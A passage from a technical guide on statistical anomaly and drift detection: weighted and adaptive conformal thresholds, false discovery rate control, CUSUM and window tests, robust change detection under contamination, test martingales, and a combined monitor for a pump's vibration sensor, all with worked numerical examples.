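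The paper replaces the ranking with a smooth estimate of the score distribution, so the p-values have no minimum. On the breast-cancer data, the weighted version caught 35% of anomalies. The method loses the exact guarantee, and on one dataset the share of false alarms was slightly too high.

Engineers usually estimate the density ratio by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The weights are the classifier's odds that an input is new, corrected for the sizes of the two sets. If the classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, they do not overlap and the weights are useless. Smaller errors in the weights do limited harm. In the pump example, an engineer who assumed 30% high load instead of 50% would get a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%.

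The choice of inputs to the classifier matters more. If they include vibration as well as load, a worn bearing makes high vibration more common in the new data. Old readings with high vibration then get larger weights and the threshold rises, which hides the fault. Hennhöfer and Preisach clip the most extreme weights, which limits this effect but does not remove it. It is safer to estimate the weights only from quantities that describe operating conditions, such as load and air temperature.

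Two recent methods test a density ratio. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) tests, as data arrive, whether a proposed ratio makes the old inputs resemble the new ones. *WATCH* (2025) checks for extreme weighted p-values, which are evidence that the ratio is wrong or that the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

### Adaptive conformal inference

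Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do without a density ratio and correct the threshold from its past errors. They designed the method for prediction intervals, but it carries over directly to alarms. The detector raises an alarm when the p-value is at most αₜ, and after each input it updates this level by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a 1% target and the researchers' step size of 0.005, a false alarm lowers the level by 0.00495 and any other input raises it by 0.00005. One false alarm therefore cancels out 99 inputs without one.

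After T inputs, the average error rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

The detector raises no alarms when αₜ is below 0 and raises one at every step when αₜ is above 1, so αₜ always returns towards the range from 0 to 1. The sum of its updates therefore stays bounded, and the gap between the average alarm rate and its target shrinks as the number of steps T grows. The proof needs no assumption about how the data change.

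For a 1% target, however, the bound is loose for a long time. With γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 1%, it is 199/T.

| Inputs | Time at one input a minute | Guaranteed range for the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 0 to 21% |
| 10,000 | 7 days | 0 to 3% |
| 100,000 | 69 days | 0.8% to 1.2% |

A smaller step size makes the bound looser still. At 0.0005, the bound would allow a false-alarm rate of up to 21% after 10,000 inputs. But 0.005 is already half of the 1% target, so two false alarms in a row take the level almost to zero. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 with a target of 10%, where each error lowers the level by a much smaller fraction.

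Actual performance is usually better than the bound, which allows for the worst possible starting level. In a simplified calculation, Gibbs and Candès replace that worst case with the distance between the starting level and the right one. If drift has moved the right level from 0.01 to 0.001, the average excess after 1,000 inputs is at most 0.18 percentage points. The bound covers only the average false-alarm rate, so at a rate of 1% over 10,000 inputs, all 100 false alarms could still occur within two hours.

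### When the detector adjusts away a real fault

The update requires a record of which alarms were false. With prediction intervals, the true value arrives later and shows whether an alarm was false. An unlabelled monitor has no such check, and an engineer may be tempted to count every alarm as false and hold the alarm rate at 1%.

Suppose the detector has 999 reference scores and a fault makes every reading score higher than all of them, so each p-value is 0.001. With a step size of 0.005 and a starting level of 0.01, the detector raises an alarm on the first two readings. The level is then 0.0001, and it doesn't rise enough for another alarm until the 21st reading. After that, the detector raises one alarm every 100 readings. In the first 1,000 readings of the fault, the operator gets 12 alarms, compared with about ten from a healthy machine and the 1,000 that a fixed threshold would have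 raised during the fault.

Gibbs and Candès found the same behaviour when they predicted the volatility of share prices. Their adaptive intervals stayed close to 90% coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae through the 2008 financial crisis, while fixed intervals did not. This is good for forecasting, but a monitor meant to detect a crisis would have failed because its alarm rate would have stayed near 10% throughout.

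Martinez Gil and colleagues adapt without labels in another way. Their method ranks each of a pretrained model's forecast errors among past errors to get a p-value, and learns weights for the past errors that spread the p-values evenly between 0 and 1. On seven collections of time series, with the forecasting model Chronos, it reached an average AUPRC of 0.355, compared with 0.310 for a fixed conformal threshold and 0.265 for a threshold based on a normal distribution. Their method also had the lowest calibration error of the three.

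They report that the method detects the start of an anomaly and then quickly adapts to the anomalous data, which they count as a benefit because it reduces alarms. This is acceptable if someone acts on the first alarm, but like other updating detectors, the method could adapt to a slow fault without raising any alarm. One of their measures, PA-F1, also favours quick adaptation, because it counts a whole anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags a single point in it.

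An operator who investigates every alarm can avoid the problem by lowering the level only after a confirmed false alarm and leaving it unchanged after a real one. The update needs no labels for quiet readings, because these cannot be false alarms. The level should stay the same during an investigation.

### Limiting the share of false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 1% gives a precision of only 9% in the running example, because anomalies are rare. Operators may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false, or roughly one minus precision.

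The standard method for a batch of m inputs is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, where α is now the target false discovery rate. It then raises an alarm for the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Conformal p-values that share a reference set are not independent, since an unusually low set of reference scores makes all of them too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate, because this dependence is positive.

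The dependence invalidates other procedures, such as Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of a batch to test whether it contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues calculate that with a 5% target, the method's false-alarm rate is 20.5% for a large batch three times the size of the reference set.

Controlling false discoveries also requires a large and very clean reference set. If one input in 1,000 is an anomaly and the target false discovery rate is 10%, the procedure needs p-values of about 0.0001, which takes at least 9,999 reference scores. Contamination has to be below the target rate times the share of anomalies in the stream, which is 0.01% here. Above that level, so many of the highest reference scores belong to outliers that even a perfect detector gives p-values too large for the procedure, except by chance. An unlabelled sample of the stream would have ten times too many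 outliers, since 0.1% of its inputs would be anomalies.

A live monitor must decide on each input before the next one arrives. Online rules therefore give each input its own limit and relax later limits after each alarm. An early rule called LOND calculates the limit for input t by multiplying βₜ by one plus the number of alarms so far, where the βₜ add up to the target. If the βₜ shrink in proportion to 1/t² and the target is 10%, the limit at the thousandth input is about 0.00000006 with no earlier alarms. A conformal p-value that small would require more than 16 million reference scores.

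Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, designed rules that keep detecting anomalies when they are extremely rare and when successive scores depend on one another. *Structure-Adaptive Sequential Testing for Online False Discovery Rate Control* (2020) compares rules on New York taxi passenger counts. Inside the periods labelled as anomalous, its own rule raised 201 alarms, LORD++ raised 178 and LOND raised 137. These counts exclude alarms at other times, so they do not show which rule raised the fewest false alarms.

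*Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) makes the p-values of normal inputs independent by updating the reference set after each input. This works only if the data are exchangeable.

Drift harms these methods more than a 1% threshold because they work further out in the tail. At the threshold of 3.719 in the running example, the false-alarm rate is 0.01% and about 14% of alarms are false. If normal scores rise by one standard deviation and anomaly scores stay the same, the false-alarm rate rises 33-fold, compared with ninefold at the 1% threshold, and 84% of alarms are false. Even a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation makes 30% of alarms false. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives an example of covariate shift in which density-ratio weighting brings the false discovery rate back under control.

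Even without drift, the false discovery rate is only an average. A monitor meets a 10% target if it raises only real alarms on nine days and only false ones on the tenth, and dependence between readings makes days like the tenth more likely. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) instead provides limits on the actual share of false alarms in a given set, which are more useful to an operator deciding how many of today's alarms to investigate.

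## Detecting the drift itself

A conformal threshold loses its guarantee once new normal data stop being exchangeable with the reference data. A change detector tests for this across many readings, so it can flag a change in the stream even when no single reading is unusual.

### One odd reading or a changed stream

In the running example, where normal scores follow N(0,1), a score of 1 is ordinary, since about 16% of normal inputs score higher. A hundred scores that average 1 are overwhelming evidence of drift, because the average of 100 normal scores has a standard error of 0.1. A single score of 6 is almost certainly an anomaly, but it is weak evidence that the rest of the stream has changed.

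Some changes leave every individual reading looking normal. *CHASM* (Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two measured quantities. At first, each quantity equals a fixed share of its own previous value plus fresh noise. After the change, each depends on the other's previous value instead, with the sign reversed for one of them. The variances and the correlation stay the same. If the noise is normally distributed, the whole distribution of single readings also stays the same, so a detector that scores readings one at a time cannot detect the change. The paper's method estimates how each reading depends on the one before and monitors that relation.

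### CUSUM

The classic change detector is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up the amounts by which readings exceed an allowance k and never lets the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k).

The detector raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a limit h. The usual choice for k is half the smallest shift worth detecting. With k = 0.5 and readings from N(0,1), the sum loses 0.5 per reading on average and stays near zero. If the mean rises to 1, the sum gains 0.5 per reading on average. Without the floor at zero, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total, which a real change would first have to cancel.

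By a standard approximation, setting h = 8 produces one false alarm every 19,000 readings on average, or about every 13 days at one reading a minute. A threshold of 3.88 on single readings produces false alarms equally often. The table compares the average number of readings each method needs to detect a sudden, lasting rise in the mean.

| Rise in the mean | CUSUM | Threshold on single readings |
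|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 740 | 7,100 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 2,800 |
| 1 | 16 | 500 |
| 2 | 6 | 33 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |

CUSUM also works for gradual drift. If the mean rises by 0.001 per reading, as in the earlier example of a wearing bearing, the alarm typically comes after roughly 450 readings, when the mean has moved by less than half a standard deviation. The updating detector in that example never gave a noticeable warning. But a heatwave would also set off CUSUM, so the alarm shows only that something has changed.

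This version detects only upward drift. Adding a second sum to detect downward drift causes more false alarms but is worthwhile, because downward drift makes a fixed detector miss more anomalies.

*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that CUSUM has the shortest delay, under a standard worst-case measure, among detectors with the same average time between false alarms. The proof assumes that the engineer knows the distributions before and after the change, and errors in either can badly degrade performance. An engineer who estimates the normal mean from 100 readings will typically be off by about 0.1 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that amount, false alarms come about every 4,800 readings instead of every 19,000.

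Outliers are another weakness, because a single reading of 9 adds 8.5 to the sum and triggers an alarm. If the engineer caps every reading at 3 before adding it, each adds at most 2.5, and it takes at least four high readings to get from zero to the limit. The cap hardly affects the detection of small shifts, but a stuck sensor will still set off the alarm.

With a fixed threshold, CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm. Some newer methods instead limit the probability of ever raising one, but their thresholds have to rise as monitoring continues, so they detect later changes more slowly.

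### Comparing two windows

A two-sample test compares a window of older readings with a window of newer ones. For each possible value, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test calculates the share of readings in each window at or below that value. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares, so it can detect a change in spread even when the mean stays the same.

KSWIN, a detector based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, signals drift when the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two windows of readings exceeds √(−ln α / n), where n is the size of each window and α is the significance level. For windows of 100 and α = 1%, the limit is 0.215. The mean of normally distributed readings would have to shift by about 0.55 standard deviations for the true gap to be that large.

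D3 trains a classifier to tell older inputs from newer ones and signals drift when the classifier's AUROC reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the mean of a single normally distributed quantity would have to shift by about 0.74 standard deviations before D3 signaled drift. According to Khan and Sadaoui, D3 can identify only linear patterns of drift.

Neither test needs labels if the engineer applies it to raw readings or anomaly scores. With either test, repeated use makes a false alarm more likely. An engineer who runs a test with a 1% false-alarm probability once a day has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, if the tests are independent. Readings that resemble their neighbours cause further false alarms, because a window of 100 such readings contains less information than 100 independent readings.

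### Why adjacent windows miss slow drift

Many detectors compare the newest window with the one just before it. Suppose the mean rises by r = 0.001 standard deviations per reading and each window holds w = 100 readings. The window means then differ by rw = 0.1 on average, but the standard error of the difference is √(2/100) = 0.14, so noise usually hides the drift.

Waiting does not help, because both windows move with the stream and the expected difference stays at 0.1. If the detector raises an alarm when the newer mean is at least three standard errors higher, each comparison has about a 1.1% chance of raising one. Over the 4,000 readings that the bearing takes to fail, a series of non-overlapping windows would have only about a one-in-three chance of raising any alarm.

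For the expected difference to reach three standard errors, the windows must satisfy

w = (3√2 / r)^(2/3),

which is about 262 readings each for r = 0.001. A drift ten times slower would need windows of about 1,200. These windows are longer than the 126 readings that gave the best running average for the same drift, because detecting a change of this kind takes more data than keeping up with it.

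A fixed reference window avoids the problem because the difference accumulates. After 2,000 steps, the mean has moved by 2. With 100 readings in each window, the standard error of the difference is still only 0.14, so the change is obvious.

With a fixed reference, the detector keeps raising alarms after a harmless change until somebody approves new reference data. If the windows are very large, the test also flags drift too small to matter. With 100,000 readings in each window, a shift of 0.02 standard deviations is more than four standard errors.

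### Adaptive windows

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, chooses its own window length. It keeps adding new values to a window and checks ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two means differ by more than

√(ln(4W/δ) / (2m)), with m = n₀n₁ / (n₀ + n₁),

it signals a change and drops old data. Here W is the length of the window, n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, and δ is a confidence setting. The formula is for values between 0 and 1, such as a record of whether a classifier was right or wrong.

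ADWIN's window keeps growing while no change is detected, so it can detect slower drift than a pair of short adjacent windows can, but it may still need a long time. Suppose a classifier's error rate rises by one percentage point every 1,000 inputs, and δ is 0.05. Under steady drift, the average error rates in the two parts of the window differ by half the total change wherever the split falls, and the limit is lowest for equal halves. The expected difference first exceeds the limit after about 10,000 inputs, when the error rate has risen by ten percentage points.

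An operator without labels could give ADWIN a record of which inputs raised alarms. If a drift of one standard deviation lifts the false-alarm rate from 1% to 9%, a window of 10,000 needs about 1,100 new inputs before the limit is low enough to detect the change. CUSUM needs about 16 for the same drift, but it uses the full scores and assumes they are normally distributed. ADWIN works without that assumption and uses only a yes or no for each input. Limits that account for the variance of the values are much tighter when alarms are rare.

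### Detectors that monitor a classifier's errors

Khan and Sadaoui evaluated 15 drift detection methods in 2026, most of which infer drift from a classifier's performance. EDDM, for example, counts the inputs between consecutive errors. It adds two standard deviations to the average gap and signals drift when the total falls below 90% of its highest past value. If errors occur at random, a rise in the error rate from 5% to about 5.5% is enough to trigger the signal. The researchers note that noise makes EDDM prone to false alarms.

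Nearly all the methods need the correct label for each input soon after the classifier has judged it. In the evaluation, ADWIN and KSWIN also monitored the classifier's errors, although both can monitor a quantity that doesn't require labels. Only D3 used inputs alone, and the classifier still needed labels to retrain after an alarm.

The researchers tested gradual drift on three synthetic streams of 40,000 inputs. Each stream changed three times, and each change was spread over 1,000 inputs. The table gives the average AUROC of the classifiers, which use a type of decision tree that learns from streams.

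| Methods | Quantity monitored | Labels needed | AUROC under gradual drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDDM, EWMA, RDDM, FHDDM, FTDD | Error rate, or gap between errors | Yes | 0.58–0.60 |
| ADWIN, KSWIN, MDDM, FPDD, WSTD | Errors in older and newer windows | Yes | 0.59–0.60 |
| D3 | Inputs in older and newer windows | Only for retraining | 0.60 |
| ARF, AUE, AWE, DWM | Performance of each classifier in a group | Yes | 0.61–0.94 |

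The adaptive random forest (ARF) did best, averaging 0.94. On one stream, ARF reached 0.97 while the single classifiers performed at about chance level, so the stream was learnable and something in their cycle of detecting drift and retraining had failed.

The researchers measured neither detection delays nor false alarms, so the cause of the failure is unclear. Late alarms or retraining on too little data could be responsible. The researchers set the window size to 50 throughout, which is short for a change that takes 1,000 inputs. Even if a classifier's error rate climbed from 10% to 90% during the change, two adjacent windows of 50 would differ by only four percentage points, with a standard error of up to ten. The results are therefore good evidence for continuously updated groups of classifiers when labels arrive immediately, but weak evidence about which test detects gradual drift soonest.

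### Changes that outliers can hide

All the tests so far treat the stream as clean, apart from the cap on CUSUM. Tang and colleagues calculate how well any method can detect a change in a contaminated stream. They extend the Huber model so that every reading has its own distribution,

Qᵢ = (1 − εᵢ)Fᵢ + εᵢHᵢ,

with F and H as before and no εᵢ above ε. The outliers can change from one reading to the next in any way, so they can imitate a change or conceal one. The mean of the normal data jumps once, by κ, after Δ readings. Readings are independent, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm on an unchanged stream must be at most α.

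Below a certain jump size, no method can detect the change reliably, however long it waits. When extreme normal readings are about as rare as in a normal distribution, this floor is of the order

ε · √(log(1/ε)).

If the normal data are known only to have a finite v-th moment, which allows more extreme readings, the floor is of order ε^(1 − 1/v). Finite variance is the case v = 2, where the floor is of order √ε. At 5% contamination, ignoring constants, the floor is about 0.09 standard deviations for Gaussian-like tails and 0.22 for finite variance.

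An example shows where the second figure comes from. Suppose 95% of readings are 0 and 5% are 4.47. The normal value could be 0, with 5% outliers. Or there could be no outliers, and normal data could produce a 4.47 5% of the time, which gives a normal mean of 0.05 × 4.47 = 0.22 and a variance just under 1. If the stream switches from the first case to the second, the normal mean jumps by 0.22 but the distribution of readings stays the same.

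Above the floor, the delay depends on the size of the jump. The table gives the four regimes for 5% contamination, again ignoring constants. Jumps are in units of the noise scale, and L is log(Δ/α).

| Regime | Jump, Gaussian-like tails | Delay | Jump, finite variance only | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.09 | No reliable detection | Below 0.22 | No reliable detection |
| 2 | 0.09 to 1 | L/κ² | 0.22 to 1 | L/κ² |
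| 3 | 1 to 1.7 | L/κ² | 1 to 4.5 | L/(2 log κ) |
| 4 | Above 1.7 | L/log(1/ε) | Above 4.5 | L/log(1/ε) |

In the second regime, ordinary noise determines the delay, as it would in a clean stream. In the third, the tails of the normal data determine it. In the fourth, a larger jump no longer shortens the delay, because the detector has to rule out a run of outliers. For Δ = 10,000 and α = 5%, L is 12.2 and the delay is about four readings. At 5% contamination, the probability of four outliers in a row is about one in 160,000, which is close to α/Δ.

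The first regime also includes jumps smaller than about 1/√Δ, even in clean data, because the detector has too little data from the old state to detect them. For Gaussian-like tails, there is a gap between what the researchers prove impossible and what their method achieves, since the method needs a jump of order ε · log(1/ε)^(3/2), or about 0.26 at 5% contamination.

The theorem covers a single abrupt change, so it gives no detection delay for gradual drift. But the hidden jump example extends to gradual drift, because outliers could disappear gradually as similar normal readings take their place. Drift could stay hidden this way until its total size passed the floor. At 0.001 per reading, drift takes about 220 readings to reach 0.22.

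### Robust means in the test

To detect changes above the floor, Tang and colleagues compare the first s readings with the latest s, for many values of s. The method raises an alarm if the two estimated means differ by more than a threshold that depends on s, ε, the tails and the time already spent monitoring. A few outliers could skew plain averages, so the method uses medians for short windows and a robust mean for longer ones. It computes the robust mean by splitting the readings into two halves, finding the shortest interval that contains most of one half, and averaging the readings from the other half that fall inside that interval.

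Medians detect large jumps quickly, while the robust mean detects smaller ones but needs a lot of data. It needs about 590 readings per window after 10,000 readings of monitoring, using the constants from the proof and α at 5%. The method compares the latest data with the earliest, so slow drift can accumulate in the difference, which is an advantage over comparing adjacent windows.

In simulations with 10% contamination, the false-alarm probability stayed at its 20% target, and the delays followed the four regimes. With very heavy-tailed noise, the researchers could measure delays for jumps as small as 0.07 standard deviations, well below the finite-variance floor. The floor describes the worst case, where outliers are placed to hide the jump, but the simulated outliers were spread evenly around the old mean.

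The method needs the contamination fraction ε and the tail behaviour as inputs, and an operator rarely knows either. Monitoring many quantities also makes small changes harder to find. With p quantities, the multivariate version can only detect a jump of order ε√(p · log(1/ε)) or larger, which is about 0.53 for 38 quantities at 5% contamination.

The approach grew out of work on complete records. Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, slide two adjacent windows along the data and calculate the robust mean of each. They mark a change where the difference between the two means peaks above a threshold. For data with finite variance, they show that no method can reliably locate changes smaller than the order of

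√max(ε, log(n)/L)

standard deviations, where n is the length of the record and L is now the shortest distance between changes. With 10,000 readings and changes at least 1,000 apart, log(n)/L is about 0.9%. Contamination below that level does not make the problem fundamentally harder. Above it, contamination sets the limit.

Li and Yu also show that contaminated data can still mislead a method that resists isolated outliers. They altered some values in a record of Beijing's daily air pollution to create a false change in January 2020. An earlier robust method found two changes in the original record but only the false one in the altered record. A version of their own method found the same two changes in both. That version still relies on adjacent windows, so it would have the usual difficulty with slow drift.

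### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale combines many conformal p-values into one running measure of evidence. If the data are exchangeable, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Statisticians describe the method as betting against this. The capital starts at 1, and each p-value multiplies it by a factor:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ · (1 + b(pₜ − 0.5)).

The stake b must be fixed before pₜ is known. A stake of −1 increases the capital when p-values are small, which happens when scores are unusually high, and a stake of 1 increases it when p-values are large. If the p-values are uniform, the average factor is 1 whatever the stake, so no strategy can increase the capital on average. The probability that the capital ever reaches c is then at most 1/c. If an alarm is raised when the capital reaches 100, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is therefore at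 most 1%.

If normal scores rise by one standard deviation and the reference data stay in the old state, a stake of −1 increases the capital by about 24% per reading, taking it from 1 to 100 in about 22 readings. But the same stake loses about 4% per reading on average when there is no drift. After 100 such readings the capital would be near 0.01, and the detector would need about twice as long to reach 100 once drift began. *WATCH* deals with this by spreading the capital over stakes of −1, 0 and 1 and moving some of it between them as monitoring continues.

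The guarantee also requires independent p-values. One way to get them is to rank each new reading among all earlier ones, including those from the live stream. Drifted readings then enter the reference data, which weakens the evidence of drift but does not remove it.

Outliers can also make the capital grow, because each has a p-value near zero and multiplies the capital by almost 1.5 at a stake of −1. Twelve in a row raise it from 1 to 130, so a sensor stuck for 12 minutes could trigger a drift alarm. Scattered outliers can also raise it, but more slowly. If the reference data are clean and 5% of the readings in the stream are outliers, the capital shrinks over time at a stake of −1, but at a stake of −0.3 it grows by about 0.34% per reading and reaches 100 after roughly 1,350 readings.

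Such an alarm is correct because the stream is not exchangeable with clean reference data. But it can mislead the operator into concluding that normal data have drifted and refitting the detector on the outliers. If the reference data contain the same share of similar outliers, and outliers arrive independently, the stream is exchangeable with the reference data and the capital should not grow.

### Allowing for expected shifts

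An ordinary test martingale also raises an alarm for harmless drift. WATCH replaces its p-values with weighted ones that correct for an estimated covariate shift. The martingale's value then grows only if the data do not fit what is expected after that correction.

WATCH runs two martingales, one on the inputs alone and one on the weighted p-values, which also use the true labels. When the first raises an alarm, WATCH starts adapting to the new inputs. If the second then raises an alarm, the shift was too extreme to correct. If only the second raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed.

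The paper illustrates this with a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from patients' ages. The weights can adjust if a hospital starts to admit more young adults, who are well represented in the training data, but not if it admits patients much older than any in that data. In a third case, a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children changes how risk depends on age, but not the ages of the patients. In simulations of these cases, WATCH raised no alarm in the first and correctly distinguished the other two.

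This diagnosis requires labels because the second martingale measures the model's prediction errors. A monitor without labels could run only the first martingale, which can show that inputs have changed but not whether the change matters.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test directly whether a shift in the data harms a model's performance. They measure the model's risk, which is its average loss, where the loss could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. They call a shift harmful if it raises the risk above its original level by more than a tolerance the user chooses, and benign otherwise, however much the inputs have changed.

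The test uses a labelled sample from the original conditions to calculate an upper limit on the original risk. It then updates a lower limit on the current risk as new labels arrive and raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than the tolerance. The lower limit is valid at all times simultaneously, so an operator can check it after every label without increasing the probability of a false alarm.

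For example, a classifier might misclassify 5% of 1,000 labelled inputs. A simple bound then caps its original error rate at 9.3% with 97.5% confidence. If the tolerance is an increase of five percentage points, detecting a larger increase requires the lower limit on the current error rate to exceed 14.3%. If the true rate has jumped to 25%, this takes at least 160 new labels, and more in practice because the limit must hold at all times. More original labels would reduce the number needed, as would a bound that uses the low variance of rare errors.

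The guarantee still holds if the new data drift gradually, but the test then concerns the average risk since monitoring began. If the error rate rises steadily from 5%, the average rises half as fast, so in the example the current error rate would reach almost 24% before the average passed 14.3%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests an average over all time steps so far. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step, so some tests cover only recent data. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another change detector for harmful shifts. Its expected delay is shorter when the loss has risen more.

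These methods can work with labels that arrive late or in batches, but the labelled inputs must represent the whole stream. For an anomaly detector, the labels needed depend on the type of error. To test whether the false-alarm rate has risen, an operator has to check only the alarms. Missed anomalies are far harder to measure. In the running example, the monitor misses about one anomaly in every 20,000 inputs, so an operator who inspected a random sample of the readings that raised no alarm would hardly ever find one.

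## Combining the safeguards in one monitor

Each safeguard protects against only some failures, so an engineer who expects both drift and contamination has to run several together. The pump from the earlier examples illustrates how to combine them. Its vibration readings arrive once a minute and follow N(0,1) while it is healthy. A sudden fault raises the readings by 4 standard deviations, and the alarm threshold is 2.326.

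### Building the monitor part by part

The first part is an anchor, a fixed detector whose reference data an engineer has checked. It changes only when a person approves new reference data, so it cannot learn to treat a slow fault as normal. Fixed detectors also beat updating ones on average in the StrAD benchmark. But harmless drift makes the anchor raise false alarms if readings rise and miss faults if they fall.

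A second, updating detector runs beside the first and scores each reading against a recent estimate of normal, using exponential forgetting with λ = 0.01. Once it has caught up with a drift in either direction, its false-alarm rate returns to near 1% and its detection rate to near 95%. While normal data stay the same, the second detector adds few false alarms because the two nearly always agree. Together they flag about 1.1% of normal readings.

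The engineer has to decide what happens when the updating detector and the anchor disagree. One workable rule is to send every alarm from the updating detector straight to the operator, because the reading is high by recent standards, and to collect alarms from the anchor alone into one daily review. After an upward drift of one standard deviation, the operator then gets about 14 false alarms a day and one review covering the other 119 or so. The drawback is that a slow fault, which only the anchor flags, may wait a day for attention.

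A change detector compares the stream with the original reference data and can reveal a drift before the anchor's alarm rate has visibly risen. With the limits and the cap on single readings used earlier, a pair of CUSUMs, one for each direction, gives a false alarm about once a week. Somebody has to investigate every alarm, including the false ones.

A quarantine protects the updating detector from learning too soon. Each reading waits for a day, or 1,440 readings, before it can affect the estimate. If a technician finds a fault within that day, the operator deletes the affected readings. The delay also slows adaptation to harmless changes. When readings move steadily by r each minute, the estimate trails them by

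r(1/λ + Q),

where Q is the length of the quarantine in readings. Without a quarantine, the lag is r/λ. After a harmless jump of 4 standard deviations, the average score now stays above the threshold for about 25 hours instead of 54 minutes. During a heatwave that raises vibration by 0.001 per reading, the updating detector flags about 22% of normal readings instead of 1.3%.

The same lag makes slow faults easier to detect. For its average score to reach the threshold, a fault has to grow by about 0.023 per reading without a quarantine, but only 0.0015 with one. But the fault in a bearing that takes three months to wear out grows by about 0.00003 per reading, and a day's quarantine hardly affects how the updating detector scores it.

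The operator can undo damage discovered after the quarantine has ended by restoring a stored version of the updating detector. The stored versions have to go back further than the slowest fault the operator expects, because every version saved during a three-month fault has learned from it. Each version of this simple detector is a single number, but a neural network needs a copy of all its parameters. Rolling back also discards any harmless drift that the detector had correctly learned since the restored version was saved.

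Old versions are also useful when earlier conditions return. Park and colleagues' AnDri detector keeps inactive patterns for this purpose. They give the example of an electrocardiogram, where a person's normal pattern differs between standing and running.

### An ageing sensor, a burst and a worn bearing

The table shows how the monitor responds to three problems if nobody intervenes.

| Problem | Anchor's alarm rate | Updating detector's alarm rate | Change detector |
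|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing sensor reads 1 standard deviation too high after 90 days | Rises from 1% to 9% | About 1% throughout | About two alarms a day by day 22 |
| Sensor stuck at 10 for two hours | 100%, then 1% | 100%, then 1% until the quarantine ends | Alarm within four readings |
| Bearing wear adds 4 standard deviations over 90 days | Rises from 1% to 95% | About 1.1% throughout | About two alarms a day by day 6 |

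The stuck sensor is the easiest to recognise, because both detectors flag every reading and then stop at the same time. The reviewer mainly has to decide whether to delete the 120 readings from quarantine. If nobody deletes them, they pull the estimate up to 7 a day later, and for about four hours the updating detector misses most faults of 4 standard deviations. A median or another robust estimate would limit this damage, as would a rule that releases no readings while an alarm is unresolved.

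The ageing sensor and the worn bearing both cause more and more alarms from the anchor and almost none from the updating detector. In about 22 days, the bearing shifts the readings roughly as far as the sensor does in 90. The reviewer therefore needs evidence from outside the stream to tell them apart. A technician can measure the vibration with a second instrument. If it disagrees with the installed sensor, the sensor is at fault. If the two agree, the vibration has really increased, and the reviewer can compare it with reference readings taken at the same load and temperature. Higher vibration under the same conditions suggests wear.

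Each finding calls for a different repair to the monitor:

- If the sensor has aged, a technician recalibrates it. The anchor's reference data are then correct again, but the updating detector has learned the wrong level and needs an earlier version.
- If the bearing has worn, the operator replaces it, deletes the readings in quarantine and rolls back the updating detector.
- If the pump is healthy and its operating conditions have changed for good, the reviewer approves new reference data for the anchor.

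Only the last finding justifies changing the anchor. If the reviewer mistakenly approves new reference data that contain a fault, both detectors will treat the fault as normal. A series of small approved changes can have the same effect, so the reviewer should compare each proposed version with the original reference data as well as with the latest approved set.

Without a rollback, the quarantine slows recovery after a repair. The updating detector's estimate is near 4 when the technician fits the new bearing, and the quarantine keeps healthy readings out of the estimate for a day. A new fault of 4 standard deviations would not bring the average score over the threshold until about 25 hours after the repair, although the anchor would still catch it.

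The updating detector is worth keeping because it catches faults that the anchor misses when an aging sensor reads too low. If the sensor reads one standard deviation too low, the anchor raises almost no false alarms but misses a quarter of sudden faults, while the updating detector still catches about 95%.

### Random audits and injected anomalies

The operator can measure the monitor's precision from the labels on reviewed alarms, but finding missed anomalies requires inspecting readings that raised no alarm. Suppose an inspector checks 300 of these, chosen at random, and finds no anomalies. If the share of anomalies among unflagged readings were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.99%. The inspector can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 1% of unflagged readings are anomalies. In general, if n randomly chosen readings contain no anomalies,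 the 95% upper limit is about 3/n.

This guarantee is weak when anomalies are rare. In the running example, only one reading in 1,000 is an anomaly, so a detector that caught nothing would have a miss share of 0.1% and would usually pass the audit. To show that the monitor catches at least 90% of anomalies, the inspector would have to lower the limit to about 0.01%, which takes around 30,000 inspections that find no missed anomaly. Even the actual monitor, which catches 95%, would pass that test only about a quarter of the time.

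Audits can be more efficient if they concentrate on readings just below the threshold. In the example, scores between 1.5 and 2.326 include about 6% of readings and 41 of the 47 missed anomalies per million, so an inspection there is about 15 times as likely to find a miss as a random one. Some audits should still be random, because a fault that the updating detector has learned to treat as normal may have a low score.

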